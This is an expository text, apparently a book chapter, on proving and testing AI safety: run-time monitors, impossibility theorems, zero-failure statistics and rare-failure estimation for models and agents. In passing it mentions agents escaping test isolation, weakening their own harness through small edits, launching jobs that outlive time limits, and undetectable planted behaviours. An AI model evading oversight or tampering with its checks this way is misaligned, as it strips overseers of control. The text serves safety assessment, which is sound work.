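At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 metres. The monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds, so it must also allow for what the network could do before the next check. In the worst case, the network makes the car accelerate as hard as it can, at say 3 m/s². The car would then travel about 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it would need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if the obstacle is more than 43.2 metres away. Otherwise, it applies the brakes.

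The proof has two steps. First, the car starts with enough room to stop. Second, if it has enough room at one decision, it will still have enough at the next. This is because either the network was in control and the monitor had already allowed for the network's worst possible action, or the brakes were on and the car was stopping within its stopping distance. So the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

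This result holds however many weights the network has, even if the network is badly trained or malicious. The proof also holds after the network is updated, so the operator would not need to repeat the analysis for every new version. But it does not show that the network drives well. If the network keeps heading for obstacles, the car will keep braking and may never reach its destination.

The proof depends on the numbers in the monitor. On ice, the brakes might achieve only 1.5 m/s², and the car would need 133 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor that still assumed 5 m/s² would react far too late. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If a neural network detects obstacles from camera images, that network's errors can give the monitor wrong information, so the designers again face the problem of verifying a large network. If the obstacle can move, the designers need to assume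 a limit on how it moves, because a monitor that allowed for every possible action by every other driver would never let the car drive.

Ladner and colleagues describe a way to extend the approach to systems whose safe region is too complicated to work out by hand. A neural network learns to mark out a region that contains no unsafe states and that the controlled system never leaves. A verifier then checks both properties across the whole permitted range of states. Three tools settled all 12 queries in this benchmark, proving six and refuting six. The tasks involve only two to six quantities, such as position and speed, so this remains a method for fairly simple physical systems.

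The permission checks in an AI agent's harness are a basic form of run-time assurance. A program outside the model can block every attempt to write to a protected folder, whatever caused the attempt. The guarantee depends on the code that enforces the rule, which is much smaller than the model and easier to analyse, but must be free of exploitable faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation controls in their test environment, so a boundary can fail even if it is conventional software.

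Stopping an agent is often a reasonable fallback, but not always. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave staff without access to either copy. The designers could require it to keep the old database running until the new one passes checks, so that staff can still use the records if the agent stops.

For a chat assistant, the obvious fallback is to refuse to answer, which is safe in most conversations, though perhaps not when someone asks how to help a person who has stopped breathing. The monitor is harder to design. The car's monitor can compare a distance with 43.2 metres, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an answer will lead to harm.

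## What impossibility theorems say about proving AI safe

Even with an exact test for harm, no single method could check every program against it. Several computer scientists argue from this limit that it would be impossible to check AI systems for harm. But the limit does not rule out checking one particular system, which is usually all an operator needs.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

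In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can give the correct yes-or-no answer in every case.

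Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, though a text search can show whether its code contains the word "delete".

The proof for harm is short. Imagine a checker that could tell whether any given program will ever do harm. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

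1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Do something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops. The checker only needs to read the program's code, not run it, and its verdict would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

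### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this proof to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. In their setup, the machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. Under their strict definition, the machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when R would harm people and allows it to act otherwise.

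Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. Predicting whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as predicting this for every possible program, which no algorithm can do. Without this assumption, containing one machine would not obviously require a checker that works for all programs.

They also concede that approximate methods could still help, leaving at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Most operators would accept that, and even the strict limit in the running example allows some errors.

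The definition of containment is also stricter than most safety measures need, because it requires the control strategy to permit every harmless action. If an operator is willing to block some harmless actions, a monitor could let T run in the two-step program above and then block the command to open the floodgates, without predicting whether T would stop. Similarly, if a sandbox prevents every program inside it from deleting outside files, Rice's theorem does not apply to the property "never deletes an outside file", because all of those programs have it. The monitor and the sandbox still have the usual limits of run-time assurance.

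### Claims that AI is unverifiable and incomprehensible

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than 40 impossibility results and conjectures. One is unverifiability, the claim that there are fundamental limits on verifying mathematical proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. It follows from Rice's theorem.

Two other impossibility claims come from Yampolskiy's earlier work. Unexplainability means that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation. These claims are less secure, since Brcic and Yampolskiy list both as unproven in their survey and note that they depend on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof. They list a related result by Charlesworth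 as proven, but it defines "comprehending" a system as being able to produce correct proofs about whether programs halt. An engineer who has traced a fault in a network to its cause may understand it well enough to fix it without meeting that standard.

Yampolskiy has also argued that people cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence. According to the survey, the proof, which concerns an AI that takes every order literally, would apply equally to controlling another human or even oneself. People do control themselves and each other to a useful degree, so the proof must be about a more perfect kind of control than safety usually requires.

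Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is unattainable, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They rule out the full guarantee because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the exact rules of the physical world. The second reason resembles Dickson's objection to the guaranteed-safe programme, and it is the more serious one for most deployed systems. For example, an icy road can invalidate the earlier proof about the braking car, although Rice's theorem does not.

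### A method for every program and a proof about one

When the 2021 paper appeared, many press reports took it to mean that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied with CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

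This reply is correct, but the theorem does have a consequence for individual programs. In any proof system that never certifies a harmful program and whose proofs a computer can check, some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness. If they all had one, a checker could decide whether any program was harmful by simulating it while searching through all possible proofs. The simulation would eventually reveal any harm, and the search would eventually find a proof for any harmless program. But by Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this for every program.

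A developer can deal with this by rejecting any program that comes without a proof of safety. This excludes some harmless programs, but it lets through none that are harmful under the proof's definition of harm. Neural network verifiers work similarly when they time out instead of returning an unproven answer.

Finding a proof about one program can still be extremely hard. The preprint of the containment paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), illustrates this with busy beavers. These are Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, designed to write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 1989, two researchers found a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved because nobody had proved that they run forever. An online collaboration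 settled the remaining cases in 2024 and confirmed the record.

So mathematicians answered the question for every machine of this size, even though no method can answer it for machines of all sizes. But it took them 35 years, and each machine has only ten rules. CSER observes that engineers almost never have to worry about whether their programs will stop. That is because they write programs in ways that people can follow, but they don't write a neural network's weights that way.

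### The difference between undecidable and infeasible

No method can solve every case of an undecidable problem, even with unlimited time. An infeasible problem can be solved in principle, but the method would take too long to be useful. Most questions about a model's outputs are infeasible rather than undecidable.

If a model has fixed weights and limits on its input length and number of steps, whether all its outputs pass a given test is decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe the obvious method in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program could run the model on all of them and test each output.

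For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs of 32 bits each, L is 160 and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. A computer checking a billion of them every second would take more than 10³¹ years. But verifiers settle the standard properties of these networks quickly, because they check whole regions of inputs at once. So a problem with too many cases to check one at a time may still be feasible.

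A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test one by one. Nobody has a shortcut that works at this scale for the properties people care about, and for some questions there may not be one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant some behaviours in a model that no efficient test can find.

The same distinction applies to whole computers. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs without outside input or randomness for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, that makes it possible to decide whether any program on a real computer stops. But a single megabit of memory gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting systems to something like 2⁸⁰ states. Even then, a million computers, each checking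 a billion states per second, would need about 38 years to check them all.

They also argue that establishing a property of one computer takes a much larger computer, and that checking that takes a larger one still. This is true of exhaustive checking, but not of every proof. The proof about the braking car is only a few lines long, yet it covers a drive of any length.

### Why agents come closer to the theorem

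One call to a language model always ends, because the software sets a maximum number of tokens. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent makes these calls in a loop, which may have no limit. The agent can also save notes to files, write new programs and run them.

A user might ask an agent to run a script and delete the old data once the script finishes. Whether the agent deletes the data depends on whether the script stops. This fairly ordinary request has the same structure as the two-step program in the proof of Rice's theorem. CSER's main suggestion is to build AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but that would exclude most of today's coding agents. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and argues that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways.

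A time limit removes the undecidability. If the harness ends every command after an hour, an operator can find out whether a script will finish within that time by running it in a sandbox with the same inputs. But the limit has to cover everything the agent starts. An agent that rents a server and launches a job there could finish its own work within the hour while the job keeps running. Web pages and other people's replies also affect what an agent does, so a sandbox test may not match what happens in use.

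*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims to prove that an algorithm can check whether a general AI is aligned at a fixed moment, but that no algorithm can verify that it will stay aligned as it modifies itself. Having a second general AI supervise the first would not help, because the supervisor would need checking too. The paper concludes that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever.

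This result also allows a more cautious approach, in which an operator accepts a change only if it comes with a safety proof that a simple program can check. The system would miss some safe improvements, and by the paper's definition it might no longer count as fully general. For a hospital or a bank, that would often be acceptable. Obtaining the proofs would be harder, since a routine update to a language model changes billions of weights without producing a proof.

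### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI system, and propose that developers build systems that are easier to check by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so a network with a fixed number of layers does too. Developers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way.

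They most want to guarantee that a system stops. The simplest way is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes continuing less and less attractive:

U = R − C(t)

Here R is the reward for the state the system reaches, and C(t) is a penalty that grows with the running time t. If R is at most 100 and the penalty is e^(0.01t), with t in seconds, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 460 seconds.

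The counter is much safer than the growing penalty because it works whatever the model has learned, provided that the model cannot tamper with it. The penalty works only if the system pursues U, and a trained network may not pursue the goal its developers intended. Melo and colleagues discuss this problem, which they call inner alignment.

Once a system is certain to stop, a filter can examine its output. One proposed filter uses a "judge" function that returns true if an output is acceptable for a given input and false if it isn't. If the function returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system then passes the judge's test, and no one has to analyse the model.

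But the judge has to be right about what is acceptable, which is the specification problem again. Commercial systems already use filters of this kind, but these are trained models, so they have no such guarantee. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan. For example, it might have approved each of the three harmless-looking edits that the agent made to weaken its own harness.

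Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned with human goals. Stopping makes alignment decidable, but the check could still take far too long. Their proposal is useful mainly because it is easy to implement. Developers could set strict limits on steps and running time in most harnesses today, and these limits would also reduce the damage from an agent that goes wrong.

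### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result about individual AI systems. No system can have all three of the qualities in their title, which they define strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
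- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof first covers whether a program always stops, then extends to other properties, including harm. The version about harm assumes an AI system A that judges whether programs are harmful, always finishes, and does nothing harmful itself. Another program, G, runs A on G's own code. If A answers "harmless", G does something harmful. Otherwise, G stops.

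If A answers "harmless", it is wrong. If it answers "harmful", it is also wrong, because G then stops without doing harm. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", in which case G is harmless. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude this, but A cannot.

People succeed here only because G's behaviour does not depend on their answers. If it depended on a particular person's answer in the same way, that person would be in A's position, so Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better than AI in general. Retraining A to recognise G would not avoid the result, because someone could write a new program whose behaviour depends on the retrained version's answer.

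The problem remains even when every program has a time limit. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it will not stop within T steps. An accurate, trusted system has to answer "don't know" about this program unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The time limit makes the question decidable, but in the worst case the system can do little better than run the program and check whether it stops.

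Allowing some error doesn't remove the conflict either. In another version, the system gives probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. It still never gives an answer for at least one program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level reasoning, which a system fails to meet if there is even one problem it can never solve. An AI could answer every question in medicine and engineering and still fall short because of programs like G. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that consult the AI judging them may not be far-fetched once AI is general-purpose. For instance, an attacker with a copy of an AI code reviewer could write malware that runs the reviewer on its own code and does harm only if the reviewer approves it.

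The definition of trust is just as demanding, because proving that G is harmless requires assuming that A never makes a mistake. Someone who thinks A is right 99.99% of the time has good reason to believe that G is harmless, but no proof. Operators of deployed AI systems are nearly always in this position, and the theorem does not rule out gathering evidence that errors are rare.

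## How far testing and a record of safe operation can bound rare failures

The simplest evidence that errors are rare is a long run of trials without one. Collecting it requires no access to the weights or explanation of how the system works, and a short calculation then gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. But this limit falls slowly as trials accumulate, and limiting the probability of severe failures tightly enough takes an enormous number of them.

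### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent draws from its operating profile. The chance that all n trials succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has a 3/n probability of failing on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is about e⁻³, or 5%. A higher failure probability would make a clean run even less likely. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit after n trials without a failure. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is one in 1,000. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 99% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both versions for industrial safety software.

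In the running example, the operator wants a failure probability below one in 36.5 billion, so the number of clean requests needed is

n = 3 × 36,500,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹

That is three years of traffic without a severe failure before the operator could claim with 95% confidence that the assistant met its target, and the public would be using it throughout. One severe failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 years in total.

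The operator could instead send the same number of requests to the assistant before release. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost about $110 million. The answers would also have to be judged, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 35,000 years without a break. An automated judge would be much faster, but it would make mistakes. If it detected only half of all severe failures, finding none would support an upper limit on the failure rate twice as high as with a perfect judge.

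Even a system that meets the target can fail such a test. If the assistant's true failure probability is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of handling three years of traffic without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure probability must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

The formula also assumes independent trials, so it matters what testers count as a trial. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each of a set of safety-related prompts to a model 100 times. About 5.5% of the answers were failures even at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and 7.6% were failures at a temperature of 1. A prompt that fails 5.5% of the time would pass a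 test of three samples 84% of the time, and many safety benchmarks take only one. Repeating a prompt is a good way to measure its failure rate, but we learn little from a hundred answers to one prompt about the other prompts that users send, so those answers don't count as a hundred draws from the operating profile.

### What aviation software would need

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical requirement for life-critical software: a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would wait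 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so this target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. That is about 10,000 times stricter than the limit in the running example.

Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. Suppose that an assessor initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is

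(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is close to one half. So if an assessor has no other evidence, three years without a failure justify only about even odds of three more.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If testing one input takes a time R, and the system receives K inputs per hour during a mission of t hours with an allowed failure probability P, the expected test time is

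R × K × t / P

The next table applies this to the same 10⁻⁹ target, with tests that take a tenth of a second each.

| Inputs during use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A few weeks of testing could therefore establish the reliability of a protection system that a factory calls on once a month. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to check each answer. The assistant in the running example, at the other extreme, receives more than 1,000 requests a second.

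Repairing faults as they are found makes a system more reliable, but each remaining fault tends to take longer to find than the one before, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Butler and Finelli examined this using an experiment in which programmers removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

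Multiplying a model's failure rate by its filter's miss rate gives the failure rate of the deployed system only if the two fail independently. If a model produces a severe failure once in 100,000 requests, and a filter misses one severe failure in a million, multiplying gives one severe failure in 10¹¹ requests. But the model and filter might both fail on the same unusual request, such as one written in a rare language. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. Showing by experiment that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication implies would take about as many trials as testing the complete system.

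### Sampling where failures cluster

Testers can find rarer failures by choosing their inputs more cleverly. Suppose a maths question has 100,000 variants, and 1,000 of them contain an awkward number that makes a model fail 9% of the time. The model always gets the rest right, so its overall failure rate is 0.09%. A random sample of 10,000 variants would include about 100 awkward ones and produce about nine failures.

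With importance sampling, the tester draws half of the sample from the awkward variants, which produces about 450 failures. Each awkward variant is 50 times as likely to appear as before, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is 450/50 = 9 failures in 10,000, the same as with random sampling, but it's much more precise because it's based on 450 failures instead of nine.

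Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the search for inputs that cause failures. They took nine templates for school maths problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Their program first sampled variants at random, noted which values appeared in the failures, then sampled those values more often, and repeated this for ten rounds.

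Failures were highly concentrated. On a question template about coloured balls, a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, often failed when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, and these cases made up 82% of its failures on that template. In the best case, on one template with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 compared with random sampling. The next best combination of model and template gave a reduction by a factor of 17, and some gave almost no reduction.

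The "five nines" in the title stand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The measured failure rates were mostly well above that. On one template, they ranged from 0.025% to 0.061% across the three small models. Where the models made no errors, the program had no failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound based on the number of clean runs. The method therefore helps testers measure failures they can already find more quickly, but is little help with failures they have never seen.

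Importance sampling also assumes that failures cluster in ways the search can detect. To weight each failure correctly, the tester must also know how often each input occurs in use. These frequencies are easy to specify for a template, but nobody can write down the probability of every request people send to a chat assistant. Even if the best saving applied in the running example, the operator would need about 700 million test requests and a reliable judgement of every answer.

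### Estimates from inside the network

White-box access lets testers search a model's activations instead of its inputs for rare outputs. Wu and Hilton set the standard problem for this kind of estimation, which is to estimate how likely a model is to rank one particular token first when prompts are drawn at random from a given source. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same problem to compare existing methods with a new one. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The true values came from running more than four billion prompts through each model, which was feasible because the models had only one, two or four layers.

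Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for prompts that produce a given token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and gave an estimate of zero, which would be a dangerous mistake in a safety assessment. A third method records the activations for many ordinary prompts and splits each recording into two parts, one that directly affects the token's score and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 recordings produce 100 million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they are not, and it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

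The new method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of simulated activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the token, say the best tenth. It copies these and moves each copy slightly at random to restore the original number, and then selects the best tenth again. If nine such steps are needed to reach activations that do produce the token, the estimated probability is

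(1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹

With 1,000 simulated activations per step, the program can estimate a one-in-a-billion event without running a billion prompts.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety assessor would often prefer overestimates, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

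The new method draws its simulated activations from a description of how activations vary, fitted to ordinary prompts. Its estimates depend on that description being accurate far out in the tail, where the data contain few examples or none. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit there. A severe failure is also very different from a single token, because it has no single score that the method could increase. Even the rarest tokens in the test were about 36 times more likely than the limit in the running example.

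### Forecasting from near misses

Sometimes a test contains near misses but no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured near misses by calculating the probability that the model would produce a specified harmful output for each query. A model might refuse a question in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it.

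As the number of queries grows, the worst of them becomes more likely to produce the harmful output. Jones and colleagues found that this query's probability, p, rises fairly regularly, with −log p falling by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would have about a 1.7% chance of producing the harmful output.

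The researchers tested this on Claude models, mostly with queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

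Unlike importance sampling, this approach can give a warning before anyone has seen a failure. But it assumes that the most dangerous queries will continue the trend set by the ten worst in the test, and that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. A single user who discovers a new kind of jailbreak would violate both assumptions. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, but an operator who tested a million requests would have to extrapolate by a factor of 36,500 to forecast the assistant's first year. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold over longer ranges, but confirming that would require the large tests that the method is meant to avoid.

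### Agents that can keep trying

An agent may fail at a dangerous task many times before completing it. Testing the whole task repeatedly is expensive, so evaluators often divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used this method on a task with four milestones. Both versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 they tested failed all ten unaided attempts at each milestone.

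In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts such an agent could make once deployed before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. They found that this number depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

To see why, first suppose that the agent has the same probability p of passing each milestone. The chance that it fails all 40 tests is (1 − p)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, the highest value of p compatible with the record satisfies

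(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.088. So after ten failures at each milestone, the agent could still have almost a 9% chance of passing any one of them.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of this for any given run of four attempts is p⁴, or about 0.00006. Among B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the risk of completing the task is at most

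(B − 3) × p⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A more exact computer calculation raises the number to 185. Both results also hold when the four probabilities differ, as long as they are compatible with the record.

If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, which need not be consecutive. With p at 0.088, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same test record therefore supports only ten attempts. After 169 attempts, an agent with this p would almost certainly have finished.

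Evaluators need more tests if an agent keeps its progress after a failure than if it starts over, and the gap widens as the number of attempts increases. To show that the risk is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, they would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they don't. An agent that can save files and notes probably keeps much of its progress, so which number applies can depend on the harness. Adding a memory tool could therefore invalidate a certificate even if the model's weights stay the same.

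Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent finds no route that skips a milestone, and that its chance of success at each milestone is never higher in use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. Testing from prepared states can't establish this, because an agent might create an easier situation than the one the evaluators prepared. Højmark and colleagues had earlier found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

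Milestones may also share a cause. Suppose two milestones both depend on whether an administrator has left a password in a file, which happens 8.8% of the time. An agent that finds the password passes both, so its chance of completing a task made up of the two is 8.8%. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give 0.8%.

### When an operating record counts

Manufacturers sometimes argue that software is "proven in use" because it has worked for years without a dangerous failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a customer wants to use an existing operating system in safety equipment and has logs of about 100 million hours of operation without a failure of the relevant function. The zero-failure formula would put the failure rate at no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is better than the customer needs. But Ladkin and Littlewood think this calculation is usually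 invalid because the record does not meet the formula's conditions.

One condition is that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its perfect record, even though every other input is as common as before.

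Some uses of a record do not require the new setting to be exactly the same as the old one. If no input is more than twice as common in the new setting, the failure probability can at most double, so the operator can double the upper limit drawn from the record. This adjustment fails in the maintenance-mode example because the relevant input never occurred in the old setting and sometimes occurs in the new one, so no fixed factor covers the change. The people keeping the record may also not know which inputs matter. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a jammer.

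Each use must also be independent of earlier ones. A protection system that returns to the same starting state after every use meets this condition. A chat assistant that starts each conversation afresh comes close, but one with memory of earlier conversations does not, and neither does an agent that edits its own files. When a system carries information from one use to the next, a whole sequence of uses may count as only one trial.

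Finally, somebody must notice every failure. This is especially hard with a chat assistant, because a person may follow bad medical advice days after the conversation and never connect the harm with the answer. If the operator learns of only one severe failure in ten, three years without a report support an upper limit of about ten severe failures a year instead of one.

### Combining a record with other evidence

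An operating record is much more valuable when there is already good reason to think the system has no severe faults. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work by Strigini and Povyakalo on combining the record with this prior confidence, which is part of an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

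Let θ be the assessor's initial probability that the system can never fail severely. If it does have a fault, suppose that it fails with probability q per request. After n clean requests, the probability of a severe failure on the next one is

(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)ⁿ)

Since q is unknown, the assessor uses the value that makes this result highest. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q adds little risk, so the worst value is in between, close to 1/n when θ is high. The next table shows how many clean requests would bring the result down to the limit in the running example.

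| Initial confidence that there is no severe fault | Clean requests needed | Time at 100 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No number is enough | – |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 102 days |
| 90% | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 14 days |
| 99% | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 1.4 days |

These times are not directly comparable with the three years from the zero-failure formula, because they concern the average failure probability instead of a 95% limit, but they show how much a justified prior belief can contribute. For a small controller with a formal proof, 90% confidence might be reasonable, with the remaining 10% allowing for possible mistakes in the specification or the verifier.

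For a chat assistant, it is hard to see what would justify even 50%, because the belief must be that the assistant will never fail severely on any request, which is much stronger than believing that it seldom will. A single severe failure would also disprove the belief and return the assessor to the first row of the table.

### Common harms and rare ones

Driverless cars illustrate how the value of a record depends on how common the harm is. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in that respect. This is the zero-failure bound again. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is

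3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A much shorter record can support claims about less serious harms. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles on roads where human drivers average one injury crash per million miles. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, it would be expected to have 50 such crashes. If it had only 20, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be about 29 per 50 million miles, so its operator could be confident that it had injury crashes much less often than human drivers.

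The same 50 million miles would provide very little evidence about the death rate. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths is about 0.5, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 58% chance of a record without a death. The fleet's lower rate of injury crashes is some evidence that it would cause fewer deaths too, because many of the same errors lead to both. But it might avoid ordinary collisions well and still have a rare fault that causes unusually severe ones.

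The operator of an AI assistant can use the assistant's record in a similar way. If reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen answers and find none that are abusive, the rate of abusive answers is probably below 0.01%. At 100 million requests a day, the assistant handles 30,000 in less than half a minute. A deployed system therefore generates ample evidence about frequent problems that reviewers can recognise. The operator can also detect a change in their frequency within hours, long before any record could establish how rare severe failures are.

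### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. An updated version may fail on requests that the old one handled safely, and the old version's record contains no information about those failures.

With monthly updates, each version of the assistant handles about 3 billion requests. A month without a severe failure then gives an upper limit of

3 / 3,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ per request

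At that rate, the assistant could cause about 36 severe failures a year, but the operator wanted fewer than one. The operator would never have time to collect the three years of evidence for any single version.

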